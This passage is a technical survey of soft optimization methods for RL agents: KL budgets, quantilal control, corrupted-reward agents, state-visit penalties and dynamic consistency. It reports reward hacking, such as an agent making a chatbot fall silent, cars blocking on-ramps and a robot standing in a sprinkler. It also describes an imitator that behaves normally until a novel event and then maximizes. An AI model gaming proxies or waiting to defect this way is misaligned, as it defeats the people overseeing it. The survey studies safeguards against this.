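Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly penalize KL divergence from a base model, often with a fixed coefficient on each token's divergence. The chain rule makes the penalty easy to compute as a sum of one term per token. But the sum grows with length. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is enough for the trained model to always give a response that the base model gives with probability e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44).

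In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argued that even a tight limit on the total KL divergence can fail, because the base policy is usually only a model of trusted people. Training makes the model close to the people in one direction only. The model learns to give high probability to what they do, but it can also give some probability to things they would never do. Suppose that people never take some action and their model takes it one time in a thousand. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite KL divergence from the people.

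Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that fits how people have behaved so far, there is a slightly longer one that behaves the same way until something happens that has never happened before, and then maximizes the agent's utility function. Both fit the data equally well, so the imitator has to give the longer program at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, where Δ is the extra length in bits.

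The agent can then wait for the event and switch to maximizing. The total KL divergence from doing this is at most about Δ bits, however long the agent continues. The extra length depends on how simple the event and the utility function are, not on how much data the imitator has seen. More data does rule out simple new events, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

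The argument partly applies to quantilizers too, since the imitator gives the harmful behaviour some probability, which any soft optimizer can multiply. But a KL budget can allow a much larger increase. Suppose the imitator switches to maximizing with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million. A whole-trajectory 0.1-quantilizer then switches at most about once in 100,000 tries, while an agent with a total KL budget of 10 nats can switch about three times in four.

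The experiment that accompanied the theorem used a much less capable system. A language model, Mixtral-8x7B, played a student in a chat and also served as the base policy for an agent trained to play the teacher. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by a second model. The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty, with a fixed coefficient for every token, but the agent ignored the penalty once it found a strategy with a high enough reward. A coefficient large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then designed the agent so that its total KL divergence over a 256-token transcript could not exceed a set budget, which they raised to 10 or 20 nats.

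With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Once both sides had fallen silent, the base model predicted that the silence would continue, so the agent used most of its budget in the first few responses and very little afterwards. With 10 nats, it tried the same strategy with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

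Lengthening the chats with the same total budget lowered the KL divergence per token but did not make empty responses less frequent. They stayed about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget, because a longer chat left more room for them after the switch. Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers should think about the total KL divergence, not the amount per token.

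A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to always do something that has a base probability of one in 22,000. They also argued that the silence was much rarer than this among real teachers, doubting that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing, though they did not measure this. The experiment involved only a few training runs, and the harm was mild. It does not test the idealized imitator, and the researchers say that their systems were too weak to show the full failure.

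KL divergence still has one advantage over some other measures. A policy with a finite KL divergence from the base policy gives zero probability to any action that the base policy never takes. A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event, does not guarantee this. With a limit of 0.05, an agent may do something one time in twenty that the base policy never does. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its utility function, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted one.

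They propose keeping the KL limit but changing the base policy to a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the trusted people gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people would, so any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the people.

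A limit on density ratios carries over in the same way. If a policy never makes anything more than 1/q times as likely as the pessimistic imitator does, it also never makes anything more than 1/q times as likely as the people do. Under the KL limit, however, the agent could still have a one-in-five chance of taking an action that the people would take one time in a million. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator, so they did not test it.

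## Limiting how often each state is visited

Quantilizing each action separately can exceed its limit because the agent may reach costly states far more often than the base policy does. *Quantilal control* instead limits how much more of its time the agent can spend in any state than the base policy does, without limiting how often it takes any single action. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an exact algorithm for finding the best such policy.

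### A game over hidden penalties

The setting is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, in which each state s has a proxy reward R(s). The agent knows the rewards, the starting distribution over the states and how its actions move it between them. Step n, counting from 0, has weight (1 − λ)λⁿ, where the discount factor λ is between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less and the weights add up to 1.

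A policy's *state-visit distribution* is the share of this weighted time that it spends in each state. The agent's share for state s is d(s), and the base policy's is b(s). The agent's average reward is Σ d(s)R(s).

Each state also has a hidden penalty P(s) ≥ 0 that the proxy reward omits. The agent knows only that the penalty averages at most 1 under the base policy:

Σ b(s)P(s) ≤ 1.

Now suppose an adversary sees the agent's policy and chooses the worst penalty that this condition allows. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

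Σ d(s)[R(s) − ηP(s)]

against this adversary, where the number η sets how much the penalty matters. The agent's average penalty is

Σ d(s)P(s) = Σ b(s)P(s) × d(s)/b(s),

which is at most the largest ratio d(s)/b(s) of any state. As in the one-shot case, the adversary can reach this maximum by putting the whole penalty, 1/b(s), on the state with the largest ratio. The agent's best policy therefore maximizes

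Σ d(s)R(s) − η × (largest d(s)/b(s)).

If the agent ever visits a state that the base policy never visits, the adversary can make the penalty there arbitrarily large, so the agent avoids such states.

A designer can interpret η as the average amount by which the proxy reward overestimates the true reward under the base policy. The value of the game is then a lower bound on the agent's true average reward.

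The agent has to get from one state to another, so it can't divide its time among states in any proportions it likes. If it could, the best choice would be an ordinary quantilizer over states, which keeps the best fraction of the base policy's time.

### A pump with three pressures

A pump runs at low, medium or high pressure and produces 0, 1 or 2 units a minute, respectively. It starts at low. At low or medium pressure, the operator can raise the pressure by one level or reset it to low. At high pressure, an automatic valve takes over and keeps the pressure high with probability ¼, otherwise resetting it to low.

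The base policy is a human operator who raises the pressure one time in four. With λ = 0.8, the pump spends 80% of the weighted time at low pressure, 16% at medium and 4% at high. With η = 0.1, the worst-case score in the table is the average output minus 0.1 times the largest visit ratio.

| Agent | Raises at low | Raises at medium | Time at low, medium, high | Average output | Largest visit ratio | Worst-case score |
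|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 80%, 16%, 4% | 0.24 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Per-step, q = 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 55%, 28%, 17% | 0.62 | 4.3 | 0.19 |
| Quantilal policy | 1 | 0.25 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.60 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1 | 38%, 31%, 31% | 0.92 | 7.7 | 0.15 |

The per-step quantilizer raises the pressure 2.5 times as often as the human does, the most its limit allows, but it keeps the pump at high pressure 4.3 times as long. The quantilal policy raises the pressure from low four times as often as the human, which a per-step limit of 2.5 would forbid. But it spends no more than 2.5 times as long as the human at any pressure, and it produces almost as much as the per-step quantilizer.

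If each minute at high pressure has a hidden cost of 25, the average cost is 1 under the base policy, 4.3 under the per-step agent and 2.5 under the quantilal policy. If the proxy overestimates the true reward by 0.1 on average under the human operator, the quantilal policy's true average reward is at least 0.35, while the human's could be as low as 0.14.

### What the best policy looks like

Unlike a whole-trajectory quantilizer, a quantilal policy needs no memory of the past, because its score depends only on its state-visit distribution. Any policy that uses memory can be replaced by a *Markov* policy, which looks only at the current state and the step number. In each state at each step, the Markov policy chooses every action as often as the original does on average when it is in that state at that step. The two policies then have the same chance of being in each state at every step, so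 they get the same score.

With the weights (1 − λ)λⁿ, the agent can ignore the step number too. Each step has λ times the weight of the step before it, so the weighted time in every state s satisfies

d(s) = (1 − λ) × (probability of starting in s) + λ × (weighted time that moves into s).

Averaging an agent's action probabilities in each state over all the steps, using the same weights, preserves this balance. The resulting policy is *stationary*, meaning that its action probabilities in a state don't depend on the step.

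An ordinary maximizer in a Markov decision process never needs to randomize, but a quantilal agent usually does. If the agent always raised the pressure at medium, it would be the maximizer in the table, with a worst-case score of 0.15. If it always reset the pressure at medium, it would spend 2.8 times as long there as the human does, and score 0.17. If it raised the pressure one time in four, it would spend 2.5 times as long as the human at both medium and high pressure, and score 0.35. The adversary's best penalty is 2.125 at medium pressure and 16.5 at high. Under that penalty, raising and resetting at medium are worth the same, so the agent loses nothing by mixing them.

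Finding the policy takes a single linear program, which is a problem of maximizing a linear quantity under linear conditions. The unknowns are a number V and, for each state s and action a, the share of time x(s, a) that the agent spends in s taking a. The program maximizes V under these conditions:

- the shares are non-negative and add up to 1;
- the time in each state satisfies the balance equation above;
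- the agent spends no time in states that the base policy never visits;
- for every other state s, V is at most the average reward minus η times the time spent in s, divided by b(s).

Dividing x(s, a) by the total time in s gives the probability of taking action a in s. The pump, with two actions at each pressure, needs only seven unknowns. Kosoy proved that the method takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Ordinary planning also takes polynomial time.

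### Dependence on the starting state

A quantilal policy depends on the starting distribution, because the base policy's shares b(s) depend on it. An ordinary maximizer's best policy is the same wherever it starts, since the best action in a state depends only on what can happen from there.

Suppose the pump has reached medium pressure, and the agent solves the problem again as if it were starting there. From medium, the human operator would spend 60% of the weighted time at low pressure, 32% at medium and 8% at high. With η still at 0.1, the original policy, which raises the pressure at medium only one time in four, now scores 0.59. Always raising the pressure scores 0.67 and is the best policy.

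This happens because the adversary's limit has changed. Starting from low, it could put a penalty of up to 25 on high pressure. Starting from medium, the base policy spends twice as much time at high pressure, so the largest penalty is 12.5. The agent has learned nothing new about the pump, but it now treats high pressure as half as dangerous. An agent that solved the problem again every minute would always raise the pressure, and so become the maximizer in the table. Quantilal control therefore isn't dynamically consistent, and the guarantee holds only if the agent keeps the policy it computed at the start.

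### Costs that belong to states

The guarantee relies on the assumption that hidden costs attach to states and add up over time. That assumption fails for the earlier agent whose share trades spell out a harmful program. If the state is just the latest trade and the program has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, that agent may spend as much time in each state as the base policy does, so the limit on visits would not prevent the harm.

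The designer can fix the problem by including more of the past in the state, because the definition of a state determines which patterns of harm the agent guards against. If the state records the whole history, limiting visits to states is the same as limiting the density ratio of every trajectory, so the agent maximizes expected utility under a whole-trajectory limit, as described earlier. But the number of states, and with it the size of the linear program, then grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the task instead consists of separate games and each state records only the current game and the option chosen in it, the limit reduces to quantilizing each game separately.

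### Picking a state at random and staying there

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) used random choice among states without a base policy. In their model, the agent sees a reward for each state, but in some *corrupt* states the observed reward differs from the true one. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

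Their agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. They proved a bound on its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets per step than an agent that knows the true rewards. The bound assumes that:

- rewards are between 0 and 1, and at most m of the N states are corrupt;
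- the agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in any state;
- for every δ, at most a share δ of the states has a true reward below δ, so at least half the states are worth ½ or more.

Under these assumptions, at least (1 − δ)N states pass the threshold, and at worst m of them are corrupt and worthless. The agent's average true reward is then at least

δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which gives a regret of at most

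1 − (1 − √(m/N))².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues showed that under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward and one that tries to infer the true reward from it can both have nearly the worst possible regret.

The agent is close to a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over states. It relies on there being few corrupt states, much as quantilal control relies on the base policy behaving well. It gives no protection against states that are dangerous to visit even once, because the agent has to visit every state before it chooses.

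Randomizing over states rather than actions can make an agent less likely to end up in a corrupt state. In one example, a single action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. If there are many actions, an agent that randomizes over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that randomizes over the two states ends up there half the time.

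Randomizing over high-scoring policies can fail similarly, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. For problems where the agent can't stay in one place, Everitt and colleagues gave each candidate policy its own set of states that supply its reward, with no overlap between sets. The agent draws a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy whose set contains it. This version has a weaker bound, and they called it impractical because the agent would have to evaluate every stationary policy.

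They tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the rest were worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, averaged a true reward of about 0.03 at most. With δ = 0.2, the randomizing agent averaged 0.38, 0.59 and 0.74 with one, two and four goal tiles. These are close to the 0.45, 0.6 and 0.72 that choosing evenly among the tiles that showed high rewards would give.

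The results varied widely between runs because the agent earned almost nothing when it settled on the corrupt tile. With one goal tile and δ = 0.8, the value derived from the bound, the average reward was only 0.05. Most tiles were worth 0.1, so the grid did not meet the assumption about high rewards and the bound did not apply.

### Penalizing changes in state visits

Large problems have too many states for a linear program. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead trained neural networks with a penalty on the difference between their visits to state-action pairs and the base policy's. They measured this difference with the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the density ratio averaged over the agent's visits, minus 1. It equals 1/q − 1 for a quantilizer whose cutoff doesn't split any option.

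Their theory replaces the assumption about hidden costs with one about correlation. Suppose the proxy reward and the true reward have correlation r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy minus r times the true reward is then an error term with mean 0 and variance 1 − r². The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of this error under the agent to √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives

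true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with both gains measured in standard deviations above the base policy's average. If the right side is positive, the agent is sure to do better than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that in some problems no policy makes it positive, even though a better policy exists.

The bound also holds for states alone when rewards depend only on the state, as with the pump. The quantilal policy has a chi-squared divergence of 0.5625 and a proxy gain of 0.70, so the bound is positive if r is above 0.35. For the per-step 0.4-quantilizer, r needs to be above only 0.28. By this measure the per-step agent is safer, although it spends 4.3 times as long at high pressure as the human does. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratios, so a large ratio in a rarely visited state may add little to it.

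For rare events, a chi-squared limit is stricter than a KL limit but looser than a quantilizer's. A 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9. An agent limited to that divergence can spend at most 0.3% of its time in a state where the base policy spends one millionth, compared with the earlier maximums of 20% for a KL limit and 0.001% for the quantilizer.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that a penalty on action probabilities can't give a guarantee like theirs, for any divergence in a broad family and any scaling of the penalty. Their counterexample has a good state that the agent can leave but never return to, and a bad state with a higher proxy reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a base policy with a 1% chance of leaving the good state at each step spends about half its time in each state. A policy with a 2% chance of leaving spends about two thirds of its time in the bad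 state. The KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is only about 0.004 nats in the good state and zero in the bad state, and it shrinks further as the discount factor approaches 1.

Their training method, ORPO, estimates the density ratios with a second network that learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the base policy's. The agent's reward falls as the estimated ratio rises, and the two networks train in turn. The researchers compared this with penalties on action probabilities in simulations where the proxy was known to mislead:

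- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the agent's cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In glucose monitoring, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
- In a small gridworld, a robot that waters tomatoes could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants looked watered.

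The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the strength of each penalty that worked best. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
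| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the glucose task, nearly all of the improvement came from penalizing divergence from the base policy in state visits instead of in actions. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step can stay close to the base policy's action probabilities while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The choice of divergence made little difference in this task but mattered more in the gridworld.

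The researchers chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a real designer can't see, although the penalties on visits also worked over a wider range of strengths. In the traffic environment with the chi-squared divergence, penalizing visits to states alone, which are what quantilal control limits, did worse (−2.18) than penalizing actions (−1.29).

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of penalty are identical, because the model doesn't influence which prompts it gets. They differ once a model holds a longer conversation or uses tools, since its earlier actions then affect the inputs it gets later.

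*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) again uses an adversary. The agent maximizes its average reward under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Solving the adversary's problem exactly replaces the penalty on √χ² with one on √(χ² − g²), where g is the proxy gain. In the pump example with r = 0.5, this raises the quantilal policy's guaranteed gain from 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations. As in quantilal control, the adversary can make the reward arbitrarily bad wherever the base policy never goes.

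Liu and colleagues reported higher worst-case returns than ORPO in five environments, which is unsurprising because their method optimizes worst-case return. Their agents also had higher average rewards, with less variation, over a wide range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward, which is stronger evidence for the method.

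## Does a soft optimizer keep to its plan?

A quantilal agent that solves its problem again every minute becomes a maximizer, even if it learns nothing new in between. Other soft optimizers run the same risk if they measure their limit from a starting point, because each recalculation moves that point.

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, at every later step, it still chooses the plan it judged best at the start. A plan can include responses to events, so an agent that brakes when a pedestrian steps into the road may be following its plan. An inconsistent agent departs from its plan in a situation the plan already covered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses a wider family of problems, in which each choice seems to suit a person's concerns but the series of choices serves them badly.

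### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

The problem can arise even without risk. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and can reconsider the plan later. He concluded that, in general, the person would not follow the original plan.

Suppose someone gives a weight of 1 to a reward today, 0.5 to one tomorrow, and 0.45 to one the day after. On Monday, 10 points on Tuesday are worth 5 and 12 points on Wednesday are worth 5.4, so the person plans to wait for Wednesday. On Tuesday, the 10 points are worth 10 and the 12 points are worth 6, so the person takes the 10. The rewards haven't changed, but their weights have, because the weights depend on how far away the rewards are. Strotz proved that someone who keeps re-evaluating will keep to the original plan only if the weights fall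 by the same proportion with each unit of delay, because the relative weight of any two dates then stays the same as they approach.

Economists distinguish three ways to handle such a conflict. A *naive* agent makes a new plan at every step, as if it were going to follow it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually follow. A *resolute* agent keeps to its first plan even when a fresh calculation would favour something else. Strotz described naive and sophisticated behaviour, and also *precommitment*, in which a person removes their own future options or arranges a penalty for deviating. McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defended resolute choice, which needs no outside constraint.

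*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

### A fresh cutoff at every roll

A naive quantilizer *re-quantilizes* at every step. It computes a new top-q cutoff over the rest of the trajectory and takes one action from the resulting plan.

In the dice game with q = ¼, a re-quantilizing agent makes its first roll exactly as the whole-trajectory quantilizer does, averaging 5.06. It then takes the top quarter of the second roll alone, so whatever the first roll was, it gets a 6 two thirds of the time and a 5 one third of the time, for an average of 5.67. Its sum averages 10.72, compared with 10.11 for the agent that keeps to the plan.

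| Pair | Density ratio under the original plan | Density ratio when re-quantilizing |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 4 | 10 |
| (5, 6) | 4 | 7.3 |
| (4, 6) | 4 | 4.7 |
| (3, 6) | 3 | 2 |
| (6, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| (3, 5) | 0 | 1 |

The agent's original plan made no pair more than 4 times as likely, but its actions make a double six 10 times as likely. If a double six has a hidden cost of 36, the expected cost is 10 instead of 4.

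The error can make the agent select too hard or not hard enough. After a 6, the plan left the agent a fraction of 0.625, so a fresh quarter selects much harder. After a 3, the plan left it 0.125, so a fresh quarter selects less hard, and the agent sometimes rolls (3, 5), which the plan had ruled out.

How much damage this does depends on the task. Consider the following cases:

- When the agent picks a number from 000 to 999 digit by digit with q = 0.1, the first cutoff leaves 900 to 999, the next leaves 990 to 999, and the last leaves 999. The re-quantilizing agent ends up exactly where a per-step quantilizer does.
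- In the 100 separate games with normally distributed scores, the agent gains 1.755/√100 standard deviations in the first game, 1.755/√99 in the next, and so on up to 1.755 in the last. The total is about 33, compared with 17.6 for the whole-trajectory quantilizer and 175.5 for the per-step one. It selects harder and harder as the end approaches.
- In the twelve-step scheme that pays only on completion, the fresh cutoffs make little difference until the last few steps. If the scheme's actions don't otherwise affect how trajectories rank, the agent completes it about 20 times as often as the base policy, twice what the whole-trajectory limit allows.

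In the 100 games, the total gain can be modest even though the limit no longer holds. An option with an extremely high score in one game can by itself put the whole remaining trajectory in the top tenth, so that option's density ratio approaches 10. If this happens in every game, the ratios multiply to nearly 10^100.

Re-quantilizing is harmless when the agent's early actions don't use up any of its allowance. If only the second roll counted, every first face would have a density ratio of 1 and the fraction left would still be ¼, so quantilizing again at ¼ would match the plan. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* uses "effective consistency" for a similar situation, in which a consumer's tastes change but the plan never needs revising.

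*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead is inconsistent, because its horizon moves forward with it, while an agent with a fixed lifetime is consistent. If a quantilizer applies the fraction q afresh at every step, its cutoff moves forward in the same way. A quantilizer therefore needs a cutoff defined by a fixed start as well as an end.

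### An agent that expects to recalculate

A sophisticated quantilizer takes into account that it will sample from a new top quarter on the second roll. Its best first roll depends on its goal.

Suppose the agent picks its first roll from the top quarter of its options, ranked by how the game will really continue. The second roll will average 5.67 whatever the first roll is, so the agent picks a 6 first with probability 2/3 and a 5 with probability 1/3. It then acts just like the per-step ¼-quantilizer, which makes a double six 16 times as likely as with fair dice. Foresight makes the agent consistent over time here, but it weakens the limit on how much more likely the agent can make any outcome.

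Suppose instead that the agent wants to keep every pair within 4 times its base probability. Its later behaviour then limits what it can do now, as Strotz described. After any first face, it will roll a 6 four times as often as the base policy, so it can't make any first face more likely than the base policy does. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it can't make any face less likely either, so it has to roll the first die fairly.

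| Quantilizer with q = ¼ | Average sum | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps to the first plan | 10.11 | 4 |
| Naive: re-quantilizes | 10.72 | 10 |
| Sophisticated, cutoff on each roll | 11.33 | 16 |
| Sophisticated, limit on each pair | 9.17 | 4 |

The last agent respects the limit but gains less because it cannot commit to a plan, and the shortfall grows with the number of steps. In the 100 separate games with q = 0.1, it will use the whole allowance in the last game, so it must copy the base policy in every earlier one. Its total gain is 1.755 standard deviations, a tenth of what the resolute agent gets.

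If the agent is a program, it can easily solve the problem by precommitting, because it can store the policy it draws at the start and run that policy to the end.

### What a consistent quantilizer has to remember

The agent can reproduce the same distribution one step at a time by conditioning on its original cutoff, so it doesn't need to store the whole policy. Harold Kuhn proved a general result of this kind in game theory in 1953. A *mixed strategy* is one random choice among complete plans at the start, and a *behavioural strategy* is a separate random choice at each decision point. For a player with *perfect recall*, who never forgets what it did or knew, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy. So an agent that remembers enough can replace a single draw at the start with a random choice at each step and keep the same distribution over outcomes.

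To keep to its plan, a quantilizer needs to remember either the fraction left or the original cutoff. The fraction and the current situation are enough to choose the next action. If it remembers the cutoff instead, which is a sum of 9 in the dice game, it also needs to know its score so far and what share of the tied pairs it keeps.

An agent without this memory can't follow the plan even if it never recalculates. This is why the network described earlier, which chose its second roll without seeing the first, exceeded its limit. Similarly, an agent that restarts every morning without yesterday's record re-quantilizes if it applies its usual cutoff to the day ahead, whatever its designer intended.

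### Whether the past should matter

If the agent remembers the fraction left, its choice depends on its past as well as its present prospects. Two agents can face the same single die, with the same scores available, and one should always roll a 6 while the other should sometimes roll a 3, because they took different risks earlier. Many decision theorists find this suspicious. They use *consequentialism* to mean the principle that an agent at any point in a decision tree should ignore how it got there and consider only what can still happen.

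In the 1980s the economist Peter Hammond argued that an agent that is consequentialist in this sense and also dynamically consistent must maximize expected utility. The argument assumes that the agent doesn't care how chance is divided into stages, so a coin flip followed by another counts the same as a single draw with the combined probabilities. An agent that departs from expected utility has to give up one of these properties, and soft optimizers give up different ones:

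| Agent | Can forget the risks it has taken | Keeps to its plan | Acts the same however a choice is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory quantilizer, resolute | no | yes | yes |
| Whole-trajectory quantilizer, re-quantilizing | yes | no | no |
| Per-step quantilizer | yes | yes | no |
| Fixed KL penalty | yes | yes | yes |

The last row agrees with the uniqueness theorem for exponential values. A per-step quantilizer belongs in this table only if it ranks each action by how it will actually behave afterwards, since otherwise its plan assumes later actions that it won't take.

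The economist Mark Machina argued in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) that when someone who doesn't maximize expected utility has borne a risk, they have consumed it, but it is still relevant to their later choices. He argued that their later preferences should take account of that risk, and that they then agree with the original plan.

This defence suits the whole-trajectory quantilizer well. The designer's guarantee covers both rolls together: each pair can be at most 4 times as likely as under the base policy. The quantilizer rolls a 6 first 2.5 times as often as the base policy, so after a 6 it can make any second roll at most 1.6 times as likely. It would risk breaking the guarantee if it ignored the first roll when setting the odds for the second.

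### The same problem in measuring risk

Researchers in risk-sensitive planning found the same problem independently. In the earlier example, a player chooses between a sure 5 points and an even chance of 0 or 9, and the organizer cancels the game half the time. Judged by the mean of the best half of outcomes, the sure 5 is better before the player knows whether the game will go ahead, and the gamble is better once the player knows it will. A naive player therefore plans to take the 5 but then gambles.

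Ordinary dynamic programming fails here because it stores one best action for each state. The best action after learning that the game will go ahead depends on how likely cancellation was, which the state doesn't record.

The player can keep to the plan by tracking what fraction of the outcomes to count. In this example, the player planned to count the best half of all outcomes, and the cancelled games make up the worst half. Every remaining outcome is therefore in the best half, so the player should average all of them. The gamble then averages 4.5, and the player takes the sure 5 as planned. The fraction to count rises from ½ to 1, much as the quantilizer's fraction rises after a good first roll.

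A method by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott from 2011 instead keeps a threshold fixed and tracks the score so far. It uses the fact that the average of the worst fraction α of scores X is the largest value, over all thresholds ν, of

ν − (1/α) E[max(ν − X, 0)].

For one die and α = ½, the threshold ν = 3 gives 3 − 2 × ½ = 2, which is the average of 1, 2 and 3. For any fixed ν, the only uncertain part is the average amount by which the total falls short of ν. This is an ordinary expectation, so dynamic programming can minimize it as long as the planner knows how many points it already has. With a threshold of 9, a planner with 6 points needs only 3 more, while one with 2 points needs 7, so they may act differently in the same state. The planner then searches for the best ν.

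Recent work relies heavily on this idea. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) calls the running score a *stock* and explains it as a stand-in for the distribution of total reward as seen from the start. The agent needs the stock to tell how its present action will affect that distribution. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that even a stationary policy, which ignores the step number, can be optimal when the state includes the running score. But the objective then gives the agent few reward signals to learn from, so the paper spreads them over time.

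*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same construction to rewards learned from unreliable human judgments, and finds that a deterministic policy on the enlarged state reaches the optimum. A quantilizer still needs randomness, because its limit prevents it from putting all its probability on one unlikely plan.

The extra memory can shrink to a single constant. In an *optimal stopping* problem, the agent only chooses when to quit, for example when to sell an asset. If the payoff depends only on the state and time at which the agent stops, there is no running score to remember. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) proves that in this case some optimal rule depends only on the current state and time, once the planner has fixed the right threshold ν. Recalculating ν at each step would bring back the original inconsistency. The quantilizer's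 original cutoff plays the same role, and the agent must also fix it at the start and not change it.

Carrying a fraction instead of a score is harder to get right when the agent is optimizing a tail mean. In some decision problems, one well-known method of this kind doesn't return the best policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failures to constraints that can't all hold for the returned policy, and concludes that training one policy to cover every risk level is structurally flawed.

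Quantilizers avoid this problem when the agent controls every step, as in the dice game. The fraction left describes the base policy's distribution, which doesn't change while the agent plans, whereas a planner that optimizes a tail mean changes the distribution it is measuring.

### Maximizing a quantile is not quantilizing

Some agents maximize a quantile of the total reward. For example, a physician might want the best result that a patient will exceed with 90% probability. This objective differs from a quantilizer's, despite the similar name. An agent that maximizes a quantile has no base distribution and no limit on how likely it makes anything, and it always takes the policy with the highest quantile. In the earlier choice between a sure 4.5 points and a gamble, an agent that maximizes the 90th percentile always gambles, whereas a quantilizer that ranks policies by expected utility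 puts the sure points first.

Both have the problem that the cutoff moves when the agent recalculates. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the later part of a quantile-optimal policy may not be optimal for the steps that remain. In the game with a possible cancellation, the 70th percentile of the total is 5 for the sure option and 0 for the gamble, which scores 9 only a quarter of the time. Once the game goes ahead, the 70th percentile of the gamble is 9, so a naive agent switches to it.

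*Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) solves this by including the quantile level in the state. When the agent learns which state comes next, it replaces its level τ with a new one, such that the average of the new levels over all possible next states is at most τ. In the example, the cancelled branch takes level 1, because the agent can't change the outcome there. The other branch then gets 0.4, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7. At the 40th percentile the sure option is worth 5 and the gamble 0, so the agent keeps to its plan. The level falls after good news, which makes the agent more cautious.

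Li and colleagues argue that the usual notion of consistency doesn't fit quantiles, because it holds the quantile level fixed while carrying out the original objective requires the level to change. They prove a different version: if one process is at least as good as another at every level after the first step, it was also at least as good at the start. Their method takes more computation than ordinary planning, since the value at one level can depend on later values at all levels. But with bounded whole-number rewards, the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

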